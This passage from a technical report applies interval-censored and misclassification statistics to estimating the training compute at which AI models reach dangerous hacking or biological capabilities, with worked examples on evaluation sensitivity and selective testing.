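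More of the biases in the table point up than down, but the net bias could still go either way, because one large bias can outweigh several small ones. The biases also interact. A developer that tests only its largest models gets a loose upper bound but has fewer chances of a false positive at low compute. Stricter rules against cheating reduce false positives, but evaluators who score every suspicious run as zero can end up recording uncertain results as failures. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never give false positives, and acknowledge that dropping this assumption could reverse the direction of the bias.

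The direction of the bias probably differs between fields. Cyber ranges are demanding proxies, and models given small token budgets score below their ability on them, so estimates of T for hacking are more likely to be too high. Virology quizzes are easy proxies, so a threshold for biological weapons based on quiz scores could be far too low.

Evaluators could estimate g by retesting small, older models with the best current elicitation and measuring how much the smallest passing size changes. They could estimate h by comparing the smallest models that pass the proxy with the smallest that pass a fuller test of the same harm. They could use the impossible tasks described earlier to measure the false-positive rate from cheating. Expressing g and h in units of compute requires models of several sizes made with one recipe, which developers have but outside evaluators usually don't.

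### Different recipes at the same compute

Removing every bias would still not produce a single threshold for all developers, because developers train their models differently. Moonshot, for example, found while developing K3.1 Pro that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company planned to publish the model's weights and did not want them to advance the limits of AI hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks, in which a model learns by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills.

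Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. According to Maier, the test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%.

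The two versions presumably used almost the same compute, so the drop of 9.5 points comes from the data. By Constantin's account, the original K3 scored 33.3% on this test, so the cuts undid only about a sixth of the improvement since then. But the share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

The effect on T depends on the pass mark. If the mark is 50%, both versions pass, and each gives T ≤ C for its own recipe. If the mark is 85%, the version without the cuts passes and the released version fails, so C is an upper bound on T for the first recipe and a lower bound on T_e for the second. Treating the two results as if they came from one recipe would produce a contradiction.

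Moonshot's figures don't show how far apart the two thresholds are, because that depends on how quickly the score rises with compute. A difference of 9.5 points would correspond to about three times as much compute if the score rose by 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and about 1.7 times as much if it rose by 40.

Post-training can separate recipes much more sharply. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after it. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. With a pass mark of 50%, an analyst who looked only at total compute would place T in the narrow interval between C and 1.2C, even though the score rose because the kind of training changed. Two developers with the same total compute could be on opposite sides of a threshold because they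 divided it differently.

Another possible explanation for the Moonshot comparison, which would change how to code it, is that removing the data left the underlying ability mostly intact but made it harder to elicit. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and a small amount of fine-tuning after release counts as elicitation. Evaluators could briefly train the released K3.1 Pro on security tasks and repeat the test. If its score returned to about 90%, the released model would meet the 85% mark, and the cuts would have widened the elicitation gap without raising T above C. If the score stayed near 81%, that would suggest the cuts had raised the threshold, although a better fine-tuning method might still recover the lost performance.

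## Estimating a threshold from interval-censored results

Different recipes have different thresholds, so an analyst with results from several developers has to estimate how the thresholds are distributed. Let F(c) be the share of recipes whose threshold T is at or below c. If F(10^25) is 0.3, for example, 30% of recipes would yield the capability with 10^25 FLOP or less.

We assume for now that tests are error-free, so a negative at C always means T > C. Even then, T is hard to estimate from only a few models.

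### What each result contributes

If evaluators test one model from each recipe, they collect *current status data*, meaning that they inspect each recipe once and learn only whether its threshold has been passed. Kim, Fay and Proschan (2018), in *Valid and Approximately Valid Confidence Intervals for Current Status Data*, give the example of a lung cancer study in mice. Researchers have to kill a mouse to look for tumours, so they learn only whether its cancer had begun by that day. A dose can take the place of time, as when each animal receives one dose of a substance and lives or dies, and training compute works like the dose.

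The analyst looks for the F that makes the observed results most probable. That probability, as a function of F, is the *likelihood*. A positive at compute c contributes a factor of F(c), the share of recipes that would pass there, and a negative contributes 1 − F(c). For recipes tested once each, with yᵢ = 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the likelihood is

L(F) = ∏ F(cᵢ)^yᵢ × [1 − F(cᵢ)]^(1 − yᵢ).

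Testing one recipe at several sizes gives an interval for its threshold. A recipe that fails at size a and passes at a larger size b contributes F(b) − F(a) to the likelihood. Zeng, Mao and Lin (2016) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Semiparametric Transformation Models with Interval-Censored Data* that only the two tests that most closely bracket the threshold enter the likelihood, so testing further sizes outside that interval adds nothing.

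If F(a) is 0.4 and F(b) is 0.6, the chance that one recipe fails at a and passes at b is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Treating the two sizes as two separate recipes would mean multiplying the two single-test factors, which wrongly gives (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 = 0.36.

### Pooling adjacent violators

Take eight invented models, each from a different recipe. The table gives their results and two estimates of F.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Result | Pooled estimate of F | Logistic estimate of F |
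|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23.5 | Negative | 0 | 0.003 |
| 10^24.0 | Negative | 0 | 0.02 |
| 10^24.5 | Negative | 0 | 0.14 |
| 10^24.8 | Positive | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 10^25.1 | Negative | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 10^25.4 | Positive | 1 | 0.87 |
| 10^25.7 | Positive | 1 | 0.96 |
| 10^26.0 | Positive | 1 | 0.99 |

The model at 10^24.8 passed and the larger one at 10^25.1 failed. If the tests are error-free, their training recipes must have different thresholds.

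The pooled estimate is the *nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate*, whose only assumption about the shape of F is that it never falls as compute grows. To find it, the analyst starts with the raw results as estimates: 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The fourth and fifth values would make F drop from 1 to 0, so the analyst replaces both with their average, 0.5. The sequence no longer falls, so the procedure stops. If an average had been lower than the value before it, the analyst would have pooled again with a larger group.

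Averaging is right here because the two results contribute F(10^24.8) × [1 − F(10^25.1)] to the likelihood. This product is larger when F(10^24.8) is higher and F(10^25.1) is lower, but F can't fall as compute increases, so the best choice gives both the same value, p. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. According to Gao and Wellner's *Global Rates of Convergence of the MLE for Multivariate Interval Censoring* (2012), Ayer and colleagues worked out this estimator in 1955. Groeneboom's *Nonparametric Least Squares Estimators for Interval Censoring* (2025) notes that it is also the nondecreasing curve with the smallest squared distance from the raw results.

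The estimate of F rises by 0.5 between the tested sizes of 10^24.5 and 10^24.8, and by another 0.5 between those of 10^25.1 and 10^25.4, but the results don't show where in each interval the rise occurs.

### Turnbull's estimator for intervals

Pooling solves the problem in one pass when every recipe has a single test. *Estimators for the interval censoring problem* (Groeneboom and Ketelaars, 2011) explains that once some recipes have intervals, the analyst needs a method that improves a guess step by step. The standard method is Turnbull's estimator, which treats every result as an interval. A negative at c becomes (c, ∞) and a positive at c becomes (0, c].

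The first step is to find the places where the estimate can put probability. *Gone with the Record* (2022) proves that these are the gaps that run from the lower end of one recipe's interval to the upper end of the same or another recipe's interval, with no other endpoint between. Probability anywhere else could move into one of these gaps without making any result less likely. The eight models leave two such gaps, (10^24.5, 10^24.8] and (10^25.1, 10^25.4], which are also where the pooled estimate rises.

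Now suppose a ninth developer trains two sizes of one recipe, and the model at 10^24 fails while the one at 10^24.8 passes. The interval (10^24, 10^24.8] contains only the lower gap. Let p be the share of recipes with thresholds in the lower gap, and start from p = 0.5. Korley (2025), in *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring*, writes out the two steps that follow:

1. Divide each recipe between the gaps its interval contains, in proportion to the current estimate. The ninth recipe and the one that passed at 10^24.8 go entirely to the lower gap, and the one that failed at 10^25.1 goes entirely to the upper gap. The other six could be in either, so half of each goes to the lower gap.
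2. Average over the recipes to get a new p. Here it is (2 + 6 × 0.5)/9 = 0.556.

Repeating the steps gives 0.593, then 0.617, and the values converge to two thirds because only three of the nine recipes distinguish between the gaps, and two of those three support the lower one. The other six don't affect the final estimate. In small datasets, a few informative recipes often determine the result, so it is worth identifying them.

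### Fitting a smooth curve

An analyst who is willing to assume a shape for F can use all the results at once. The logistic curve is a common choice:

F(c) = 1/(1 + exp[−s(log₁₀ c − m)]).

Here m is the point at which half of recipes have the capability, and s measures how steeply F rises. Biologists fit the same curve to lifespans. *The Replica Set Method is a Robust, Accurate, and High-Throughput Approach* describes experiments in which researchers look at each worm once, at time t. They record its lifespan as below t if it is dead and above t if it is alive, then estimate the curve from these records.

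For the eight models, the likelihood is highest at m = 24.94 and s = 4.1. Half of recipes would therefore have the capability by about 10^24.9, and the middle 80% of thresholds would lie between 10^24.4 and 10^25.5. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for m of about 24.4 to 25.5, but eight results are too few for that formula to be reliable.

A probit curve, which assumes that log thresholds follow a normal distribution, fits about equally well. It also gives an m of 24.94, with a standard deviation of 0.40. But the two curves give different estimates for unusually efficient recipes. The compute at which one recipe in 1,000 has the capability is 10^23.2 under the logistic curve and 10^23.7 under the probit curve, nearly three times as much. The data include no models from recipes anywhere near that rare, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution.

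### Perfectly separated results

If the fourth and fifth results were swapped, every model up to 10^24.8 would fail and every model from 10^25.1 up would pass. The logistic fit would then have no finite slope estimate, even though the data would look better.

With m fixed at 24.95, the likelihood is 0.65 at a slope of 10, 0.91 at a slope of 20 and 0.995 at a slope of 40. It keeps rising towards 1 as the slope increases, so no finite slope is best. Taken literally, the fit implies that every recipe has almost exactly the same threshold, which eight results can't establish. The fit also doesn't locate that threshold, because the likelihood approaches 1 for any m between 24.8 and 25.1.

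Statisticians call this *separation*. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) gives the example of a cut-off in a single variable that divides all the failures from all the successes. According to *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018), logistic regression gives an infinite estimate exactly when the data are separated.

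Complete separation should happen often in threshold data. If the logistic curve in the table were exactly right, eight new recipes tested at the same compute levels would separate perfectly about 65% of the time. Separation becomes rarer with more data. In simulations with no real effect, *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found it in 18% of datasets with 49 observations, 3.4% of those with 98 and none of those with 490. But few dangerous capabilities will have even 49 recipes to test.

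The usual cure is *Firth's method*, which maximises

log L + ½ log det I

instead of log L. I is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine m and s. As the slope grows without limit, det I shrinks to zero and its logarithm falls without limit, so an infinite slope can never win. *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models* (2023) proves that the penalised estimate exists for separated data, and gives similar results for curves other than the logistic.

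Firth's method gives a slope of about 3.1 for the swapped results and about 2.1 for the original results. The latter is roughly half the unpenalised estimate, so the middle 80% of thresholds spans about two powers of ten instead of one. With so few models, the penalty affects the estimate as much as the data do.

The penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior called the Jeffreys prior. An analyst could instead choose a prior that reflects what people know about recipes, such as that two developers' thresholds for the same skill rarely differ by a factor of 1,000. Korley recommends weakly informative priors, which rule out absurd values but otherwise let the data determine the estimate. Eight results don't constrain the estimate much, so the analyst should report how much it changes under other reasonable priors.

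### Slow convergence

The typical error of the nonparametric estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of recipes, so halving the error takes eight times as many recipes. For most familiar estimates, such as an average, halving the error takes only four times as many.

The reason is that only tests near c are informative about F(c). Suppose the analyst uses tests within a distance w of c on the log scale. There are roughly nw of them, so the random error is about 1/√(nw). But F changes across the window, which adds an error proportional to w. A wider window reduces the random error and increases the other. The two are balanced when w is about n^(−1/3), and both errors are then about n^(−1/3) as well. Gao and Wellner give the precise result, which Groeneboom proved in 1987. For large n, the error behaves like

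[4F(c)(1 − F(c))f(c)/(n g(c))]^(1/3) × Z,

where f is the steepness of F, g is the density of tests around c, and Z is a random variable with a known distribution. The error is largest where F rises steeply and tests are sparse.

In ordinary survival studies, researchers see some events happen, so the error in the Kaplan–Meier estimate shrinks at the faster square-root rate. Groeneboom and Hendrickx (2016), in *Confidence Intervals for the Current Status Model*, contrast this with current status data, in which every observation is censored. They smooth the nonparametric estimate, which speeds its convergence to a rate of n^(−2/5) if F is smooth. Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as many recipes.

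Groeneboom and Ketelaars show that testing two sizes per recipe improves the best possible convergence rate only slightly, to (n log n)^(−1/3), and only if the two sizes can be arbitrarily close together. Developers seldom train two nearly identical sizes, so the cube-root rate still applies, although narrower intervals make each recipe more informative. Groeneboom adds that the general large-sample distribution of the nonparametric estimate with two tests per unit is still unknown, which makes confidence intervals harder to justify.

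### Confidence intervals for a few models

Standard ways of getting a confidence interval can fail here. Groeneboom and Hendrickx cite a proof that the simple bootstrap, which resamples the original data, doesn't work for the nonparametric estimate at a given point. Kim and colleagues report that some nominal 95% intervals based on large-sample theory contained the true value less than 80% of the time in samples as large as 100.

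Kim and colleagues' own method works at any sample size. Its lower limit for F(c) comes from counting the passes among the m nearest tests at or below c. F is no higher at those tests than at c, so the ordinary exact binomial lower limit is, if anything, conservative. The m nearest tests at or above c give the upper limit in the same way. They recommend setting m to about n^(2/3), which is also the number of tests in the window that balances the two errors.

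For eight models, m is 4. The 95% interval for the share of recipes with the capability at 10^25 FLOP runs from 0.6% to 99.4%, which excludes almost nothing. The lower limit comes from the four models below 10^25 FLOP, one of which passed, and the upper limit comes from the four above it, three of which passed. Even at 10^26 FLOP, where the pooled estimate is 100%, the lower limit is only 19%.

With 100 recipes, m would be 22. If half the models in each group passed, the interval would still be wide, from 28% to 72%. The logistic interval for m looks much more precise only because it assumes a shape for F.

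A regulator may care more about the next recipe than about the share of all possible recipes. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (Loots and Coolen, 2026) gives bounds on the probability that the next observation falls below a given value. The widest bounds assume only that the new recipe is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any of them was equally likely to come last. Under these bounds, the eight models imply a probability between 11% and 89% that the next recipe has T ≤ 10^25.

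Loots and Coolen also offer narrower bounds. They divide the probability of each censored result among the results whose intervals lie inside its own, then widen the bounds where necessary to include Turnbull's estimate. This gives 28% to 72%. The narrower bounds were well calibrated in their simulations, but the division rule is an extra assumption when intervals overlap without one containing the other, as they do here.

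### Shortcuts that mislead

A negative result can't be replaced with the midpoint of its interval, because the interval runs to infinity. For other results, the midpoint depends on the scale. The midpoint of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP is 5.5 × 10^24 on a linear scale but 3.2 × 10^24 on a log scale. Censored-data methods instead use the likelihood of each interval, which is the same on both scales.

Midpoints also hide uncertainty because later calculations treat them as exact thresholds. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* notes that this can make standard errors too small, and that the bias depends heavily on interval length. In simulations in *Penalized Likelihood‐Based Estimation of Stratified Semiparametric Cox Models Under Partly Interval Censoring*, midpoints produced large biases and sometimes very poor coverage, which larger samples didn't necessarily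 improve.

*On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* describes a setting in which using interval midpoints gave almost the same mean squared error as Turnbull's estimator, though with more bias. Midpoints are more likely to perform this well with closely spaced clinic visits than with model sizes a factor of ten apart.

Dropping the negatives is worse, because the estimate can then be far too low or far too high, depending on how the analyst handles the positives. Positives only place upper bounds on thresholds. With the four positives alone, the likelihood is highest when F is 1 at every tested size, which implies that all recipes have the capability by 10^24.8. An analyst who instead treated the compute of each passing model as its exact threshold would get an average of about 10^25.5, more than three times the logistic midpoint.

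### Adding dates

Thresholds fall over time, so a failure from 2025 and a success from 2026 may come from different versions of F. An *accelerated failure time model* can allow for this by shifting the whole curve with the date d, in years:

log₁₀ T = μ + βd + σε.

Here ε is random variation between recipes and σ is its size. If ε follows a logistic distribution, F at any given date is the earlier logistic curve, with slope 1/σ. Thresholds are multiplied by 10^β each year, so a β of −0.4 would mean that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. Every recipe contributes the same kinds of factor to the likelihood, with F evaluated at that recipe's date.

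Suppose the model that failed at 10^25.1 dates from 2025 and the other seven from 2026. If thresholds fell by a factor of 2.5 in that year, the failure is equivalent to a 2026 failure at 10^24.7. It then no longer conflicts with the success at 10^24.8, and the apparent difference between recipes could be the result of progress during that year.

But now the results separate perfectly, because any fall by more than a factor of two would put the old failure below every success. A factor of 2.5 therefore fits the data as well as a factor of 100. The analyst has to take the rate of decline from other evidence or put a prior on it. A general estimate of gains in training efficiency is only a rough starting point.

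The date effect would be easier to estimate than F itself if there were many recipes from each year. Zeng and colleagues prove for a broad class of related models that estimates of the effects of such variables converge at the square-root rate, even though estimates of the curve converge at the slower cube-root rate.

### When the decision to test depends on the threshold

All these methods assume that a recipe's threshold is independent of whether evaluators test the recipe and at what compute. In the mouse study, this assumption would fail if researchers chose which animals to kill partly by how ill they looked. A model that includes dates has to assume independence only among recipes of the same date.

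Selective testing can bias the estimate. Suppose developers use 100 recipes to train one model each at 10^25 FLOP, and half of the models have the capability. Evaluators look for early signs of the capability when choosing what to test, so they test 80% of the capable models but only 20% of the others. They get 40 positives and 10 negatives, which puts the estimate of F(10^25) at 0.8 instead of the true 0.5. The same selection applied to 10,000 recipes would still give 0.8, with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. If developers instead published results mainly for models they expected to test negative, the estimate of F would be too low and thresholds would look too high.

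If the developers with the most compute also have the best recipes, the large models come from recipes with low thresholds and the small ones from recipes with high thresholds. F then looks steeper than it is, and the analyst underestimates how much recipes differ.

Analysts can sometimes model the reason for testing. Paulon, Müller and Sal Y Rosas (2020), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Bivariate Survival Regression for Current Status Data*, studied patients who might return to a clinic either on schedule or because they had symptoms. In a simulation with 200 patients, the nonparametric estimate put most of the probability near the two ends of the observed range, as did a model with the correct shape that ignored why patients came. A model that included the reason for the visit and used a smoothing prior came much closer to the truth.

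The same approach would require developers to record why they ran each evaluation, including whether an earlier result or a worrying sign prompted it. A simpler remedy is to fix the testing schedule in advance, for example by requiring developers to test every model trained above a stated amount of compute and publish every result. Evaluators would then learn about recipes that nobody had a special reason to test.

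## Estimating a threshold when evaluations miss capabilities

The estimates so far treat a failed test as proof that T > C. Suppose instead that an evaluation detects the capability in only 60% of the models that have it. Some of the four failures among the eight invented models could then come from models that have the capability, so the same results would point to lower thresholds.

### A likelihood with test errors

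Let s be the test's sensitivity and r its specificity. A model can test positive because it has the capability and the test detects it, or because it lacks the capability and the test gives a false alarm:

P(positive | c) = s·F(c) + (1 − r)(1 − F(c)).

A positive result contributes this probability to the likelihood, and a negative result contributes one minus it. If s and r are both 1, the formula reduces to F(c).

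McKeown and Jewell (2010), in *Misclassification of current status data*, proved that when s and r are known, the analyst needs only two steps after the usual pooling. The pooled values estimate the pass rate at each size. Since that rate must lie between 1 − r and s, the analyst first moves any value outside this range to the nearer end. The second step converts pass rates into shares of recipes:

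F(c) = [pass rate − (1 − r)]/(s + r − 1).

For the eight models, the pooled values are 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. With s = 0.6 and r = 1, the last three values drop to 0.6, and dividing all eight by 0.6 gives 0, 0, 0, 0.83, 0.83, 1, 1 and 1. The estimated share of recipes with the capability at 10^24.8 and 10^25.1 FLOP therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.83. A few false alarms would change this estimate little, since it would still be 0.80 if r were 0.9.

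McKeown and Jewell applied the method to 827 young women in San Francisco, each tested once for human papillomavirus. They assumed a sensitivity of 0.73, which allowed for infections that had already cleared, and a specificity of 0.9. The correction raised the estimated share infected by about age 19 from 58% to 76%.

The eight results only slightly favor F = 0.83 over F = 1 at the two middle sizes. With s = 0.6, their likelihood is 0.054 if F is 0.83 and 0.052 if F is 1. The failure at 10^25.1 was the only result out of order, and a test that misses 40% of capable models could easily produce it.

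As a result, the logistic fit has no finite slope, just as when the results were perfectly separated. With the midpoint fixed at 10^24.65, the likelihood rises from 0.038 at a slope of 10 to 0.048 at a slope of 20, and approaches 0.052 as the slope increases further. The fitted midpoint could be anywhere between 10^24.5 and 10^24.8, compared with 10^24.94 when the test was perfect.

### What the failures still rule out

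The three smallest models all failed. The share of capable recipes, F, never falls as compute grows, so it is no higher at 10^23.5 FLOP than at the other two sizes. If the test is perfect, the probability of three failures is therefore at most (1 − F)³, with F evaluated at 10^23.5 FLOP. Setting this bound to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.63 on the share at that size.

With s = 0.6, the probability is at most (1 − 0.6F)³, and the limit is 1.05. A share can't exceed 1 anyway, so the three failures give no bound. Even if every recipe had the capability at all three sizes, the test would miss it three times in a row 6.4% of the time. A fourth failure would lower the limit only to 0.88.

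If evaluations produce no false alarms, lower sensitivity raises the lower limit on F, the share of recipes that are capable. The method of Kim and colleagues gave a lower limit of 19% for this share at 10^26 FLOP, but that figure is actually a limit on the pass rate. With a sensitivity of s = 0.6, the lower limit on the share is 19% / 0.6, or about 32%.

More recipes wouldn't restore the symmetry. With 100 recipes and half the models passing on each side of a given size, the interval is 28% to 72% for a perfect test and 47% to 100% for a test with a known sensitivity of 0.6.

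### Low sensitivity or a high threshold

These calculations all assume that s is known. Evaluation results usually can't determine s, because with r = 1 they depend only on the product s·F(c). Suppose evaluators test hundreds of models and the pass rate levels off at 60% among the largest. Every large model might have the capability, with the test missing it in 40% of them, or the test might be perfect and 40% of recipes might still lack the capability at that size. Both explanations imply the same pass rate at every size, so no number of further tests of the same kind could distinguish them.

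Statisticians say that s and F are not *identified*. The results do give a lower bound on s, since the pass rate can't exceed it. In the eight-model data, the best fit with s = 1 is 4.6 times as likely as the best fit with s = 0.6, because the three largest models all passed. That is modest evidence, and it depends on sensitivity being the same at every model size.

Adding positive controls, which are models for which F is known to be 1, solves the problem because their pass rate estimates s directly. If k of n controls pass, the analyst multiplies the likelihood by s^k(1 − s)^(n − k) and estimates s and F together.

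Suppose six of ten controls pass. The joint estimate of s is 0.69 rather than 0.6, because the best fit has F = 1 for the three largest of the eight models, which makes their passes equivalent to three more successful controls. The estimate of F at the two middle sizes is then 0.72. But ten controls leave s very uncertain. The 95% interval from the controls alone is 0.26 to 0.88, and the estimate of F falls from 1 to 0.57 as s increases over that range.

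Medical surveys require the same calculation, but usually have better data. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) describes reference samples that typically number in the tens or hundreds, and a larger main sample. Few dangerous capabilities will have reference samples that large.

A Bayesian analyst can turn the control results into a prior for sensitivity. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), which concerns COVID-19 antibody surveys, uses a beta distribution whose two parameters are the numbers of known cases that the test detected and missed. Six detections and four misses give an average of 0.6 and a 95% range of about 0.30 to 0.86. This method fails if the test misses none, because a beta distribution can't have a parameter of zero. Adding one to each count avoids this problem.

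### When controls don't carry over

Evaluators can use a model as a control only if someone has already shown that it has the capability, so controls over-represent models in which the capability is easy to elicit. Suppose a test detects the capability in 90% of attempts on half the capable models and in 30% of attempts on the other half, giving an overall sensitivity of 60%. If evaluators recruit their controls from models that passed a similar test, three quarters of the controls will come from the easier half, and the measured sensitivity will be 75%.

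*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) found a bias in this direction in medical data. Treating the reference test as perfect led to overestimates of sensitivity, and this held under different assumptions about how good the reference test actually was.

Controls also tend to be large models, well past their thresholds, whereas failures in models close to T matter most. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, notes a similar problem with COVID-19 tests, which may detect fewer infections in people without symptoms because their viral loads differ.

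The token budget matters just as much. On AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, a sensitivity measured at 100 million tokens would be useless for interpreting a failure at 20 million tokens, because no model could finish with that few. A control from an older generation may also mislead, because newer models make better use of long attempts. Kaur proposes that anyone reporting a negative result should state which control the sensitivity came from. They should also report the budget and the control's training compute.

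### Sensitivity that depends on budget or size

If evaluators know how sensitivity changes with budget, they can assign each result its own sensitivity. Sal y Rosas and Hughes (2010), in *Nonparametric and Semiparametric Analysis of Current Status Data Subject to Outcome Misclassification*, extended the likelihood this way, for example to cover studies that can afford an accurate test for only some participants. The clip-and-divide formula no longer works, so a computer has to refine an initial estimate step by step, and evaluators still need to know every sensitivity.

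In the eight-model data, the budget for a single test can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the evaluators spent little on testing the model that failed at 10^25.1, giving that test a sensitivity of 0.3, and enough on the others to reach 0.9. The estimate of F at that size is then 1, because the weaker test could easily have missed the capability. If that test also had a sensitivity of 0.9, the estimate would be 0.56.

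Some comparisons need no correction. Sal y Rosas and Hughes show that in large samples, a test of whether two groups have the same distribution of thresholds remains valid if sensitivity and specificity are the same throughout. An analyst could therefore compare two groups of developers without knowing s, as long as evaluators tried equally hard on both. If evaluators tried harder on one group, its thresholds would look lower even if the two groups' thresholds were the same.

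Sensitivity may also depend on how far a model is past its threshold. McKeown and Jewell consider errors that occur only within a distance A of T. If the only errors are missed capabilities, and x is the logarithm of training compute, their formula becomes

P(positive | x) = s·F(x) + (1 − s)·F(x − A).

Models more than A past their thresholds always pass, and those within A pass with probability s. McKeown and Jewell study only rates above one half, but setting s to zero gives the fixed elicitation gap described earlier. A gap of half a power of ten shifts the pooled curve for the eight models toward lower compute by the same amount, so F reaches 1 by 10^24.9.

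Correcting for the wrong pattern of errors can bias an estimate more than making no correction. In one simulation with 500 observations, McKeown and Jewell introduced errors only near the event, so about 60% of observations were exposed to them. Where the true share was 0.181, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.225, while a correction that assumed every observation was exposed averaged 0.063. They removed most of the bias by simulating data from a first estimate, measuring how far the method's results differed from that estimate, and subtracting the difference. But this requires knowing A, and they point out that F can't generally be recovered from the pass rates in this model.

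Regression methods can add variables such as a recipe's date. Li, Hu and Sun (2020), in *Regression analysis of misclassified current status data*, do so for a broad class of regression models. Ignoring misclassification makes effects look smaller. In the papillomavirus data, the uncorrected effects were 54% to 69% of the corrected ones. In threshold data, the same distortion would make the pass rate seem to rise more slowly with compute than it does, and make recipes seem to differ more than they do.

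### Repeated tests and occupancy models

Ecologists have a similar problem, since a frog that nobody hears may still be in the pond. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) proposed visiting each site several times to estimate both the share of occupied sites, ψ, and the chance p of detecting the species on one visit to an occupied site.

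A site where observers heard the species on the second and fourth of five visits must be occupied, so its likelihood is ψ(1 − p)p(1 − p)p(1 − p). A site with no detections in five visits could be occupied or empty, so its likelihood is ψ(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − ψ). Detections and misses at sites known to be occupied provide the information about p. In Maryland, volunteers heard American toads at 34% of 29 wetland sites, and the model estimated that toads were present at 49%.

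For AI models, each model corresponds to a site and each independent elicitation campaign to a visit. F(c) replaces ψ, and p is the sensitivity of one campaign. Evaluators do not need separate controls, because every model that passes once serves as a control for its other campaigns.

Each of the eight models has had only one campaign, which isn't enough to tell whether a capability was absent or missed. *Integrated community occupancy models* (2021) explains that single visits alone can't separate presence from detection, apart from weak identification in special circumstances. *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods* (2015) defends methods that use one visit, but only for certain families of curves. Those families don't include a logistic curve multiplied by an unknown constant, which is the obvious choice here.

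Suppose new teams repeat every test. The three smallest models fail again, those at 10^24.8, 10^25.4 and 10^26.0 pass again, and the one at 10^25.7, which passed the first time, fails. The estimates then depend on the model at 10^25.1. If it passes, its recipe has the capability, the estimate of F there rises to 1, and the estimated sensitivity of one campaign is 0.8. If it fails again, the estimated sensitivity is 0.87, so two misses in a row would be unlikely, and the estimate of F there is 0.51.

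Repetition also restores some value to failures. Two independent campaigns with a sensitivity of 0.6 detect the capability 84% of the time, so two failures by each of the three smallest models would limit F at 10^23.5 to 0.75. To work out how many visits they need, ecologists use a formula given in *Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians*:

N = log(1 − confidence)/log(1 − p).

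For a 95% chance of at least one detection, evaluators need four campaigns if p is 0.6 and nine if it is 0.3.

MacKenzie and colleagues' model assumes that occupancy doesn't change between visits, which evaluators can ensure by keeping a fixed copy of the AI model. It also assumes that there are no false detections. *Determining Occurrence Dynamics when False Positives Occur*, a study of wolves, relaxes the second assumption by separating certain detections from uncertain ones. Evaluators could treat reproduced successes as certain and unreproduced ones as uncertain, rather than discarding those that weren't reproduced.

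Unequal detection is a more serious problem. Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) compare two landscapes in *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*. In one, birds occupy 50% of sites and each visit detects them with probability 0.8. In the other, birds occupy 80% of sites, but most of those sites are either very easy or very hard to survey.

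| Detections in two visits | 50% occupied, equal detection | 80% occupied, unequal detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% of sites | 51% of sites |
| One | 16% | 18% |
| Two | 32% | 31% |

The basic occupancy model estimates 52% occupancy in the second landscape, rising to only 64% after ten visits. AI models whose capability can be elicited only by an undiscovered technique would be like the sites where detection is hardest, and would make the estimated threshold too high. Rhinehart and colleagues found that letting detection vary between sites reduced the number of visits needed, but even ten independent evaluation campaigns on one AI model would be expensive.

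Small samples also make the estimates less reliable. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, two visits gave reasonable estimates only when p was at least 0.5, and low detection rates sometimes pushed the occupancy estimate to 1. *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models* adds that the equations can have several solutions and that sparse data make the fitted values unstable.

### A prior on the elicitation gap

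Another approach is to put a probability distribution on the elicitation gap g. If the gap is the same for every model, the test results provide information only about the sum log₁₀ T + g. Lowering log₁₀ T by 0.5 for every threshold and raising g by 0.5 leaves each predicted result unchanged, so the results provide no information about g and leave its distribution unchanged.

Suppose an analyst considers all gaps equally likely from 0 to 1.3, the cautious upper limit derived earlier from AISI's estimate. The logistic midpoint for the eight models then falls from 10^24.9 to about 10^24.3, with a rough 95% interval of 10^23.4 to 10^25.2. A hundred times as many results would narrow the interval only to 10^23.7 to 10^24.9, because the remaining width comes from the assumed range of gaps.

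The shift applies to passes as well as failures. A model that passes at C must be at least g past its threshold, so the analyst is making a stronger claim than T ≤ C. Letting the gap vary between models weakens this claim but also requires a prior on the variation.

An evaluator can improve the prior by retesting old models with stronger elicitation, which may reveal capabilities that earlier tests missed. But if a model fails again, that doesn't show the first negative result was correct. *Semiparametric Analysis of Interval-Censored Data Subject to Inaccurate Diagnoses* (2026) shows how autopsies, which reveal patients' true disease status, make estimates from unreliable diagnoses more precise. Evaluators have no equivalent way to confirm that an AI model lacks a capability.

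### Bounds that give failures no weight

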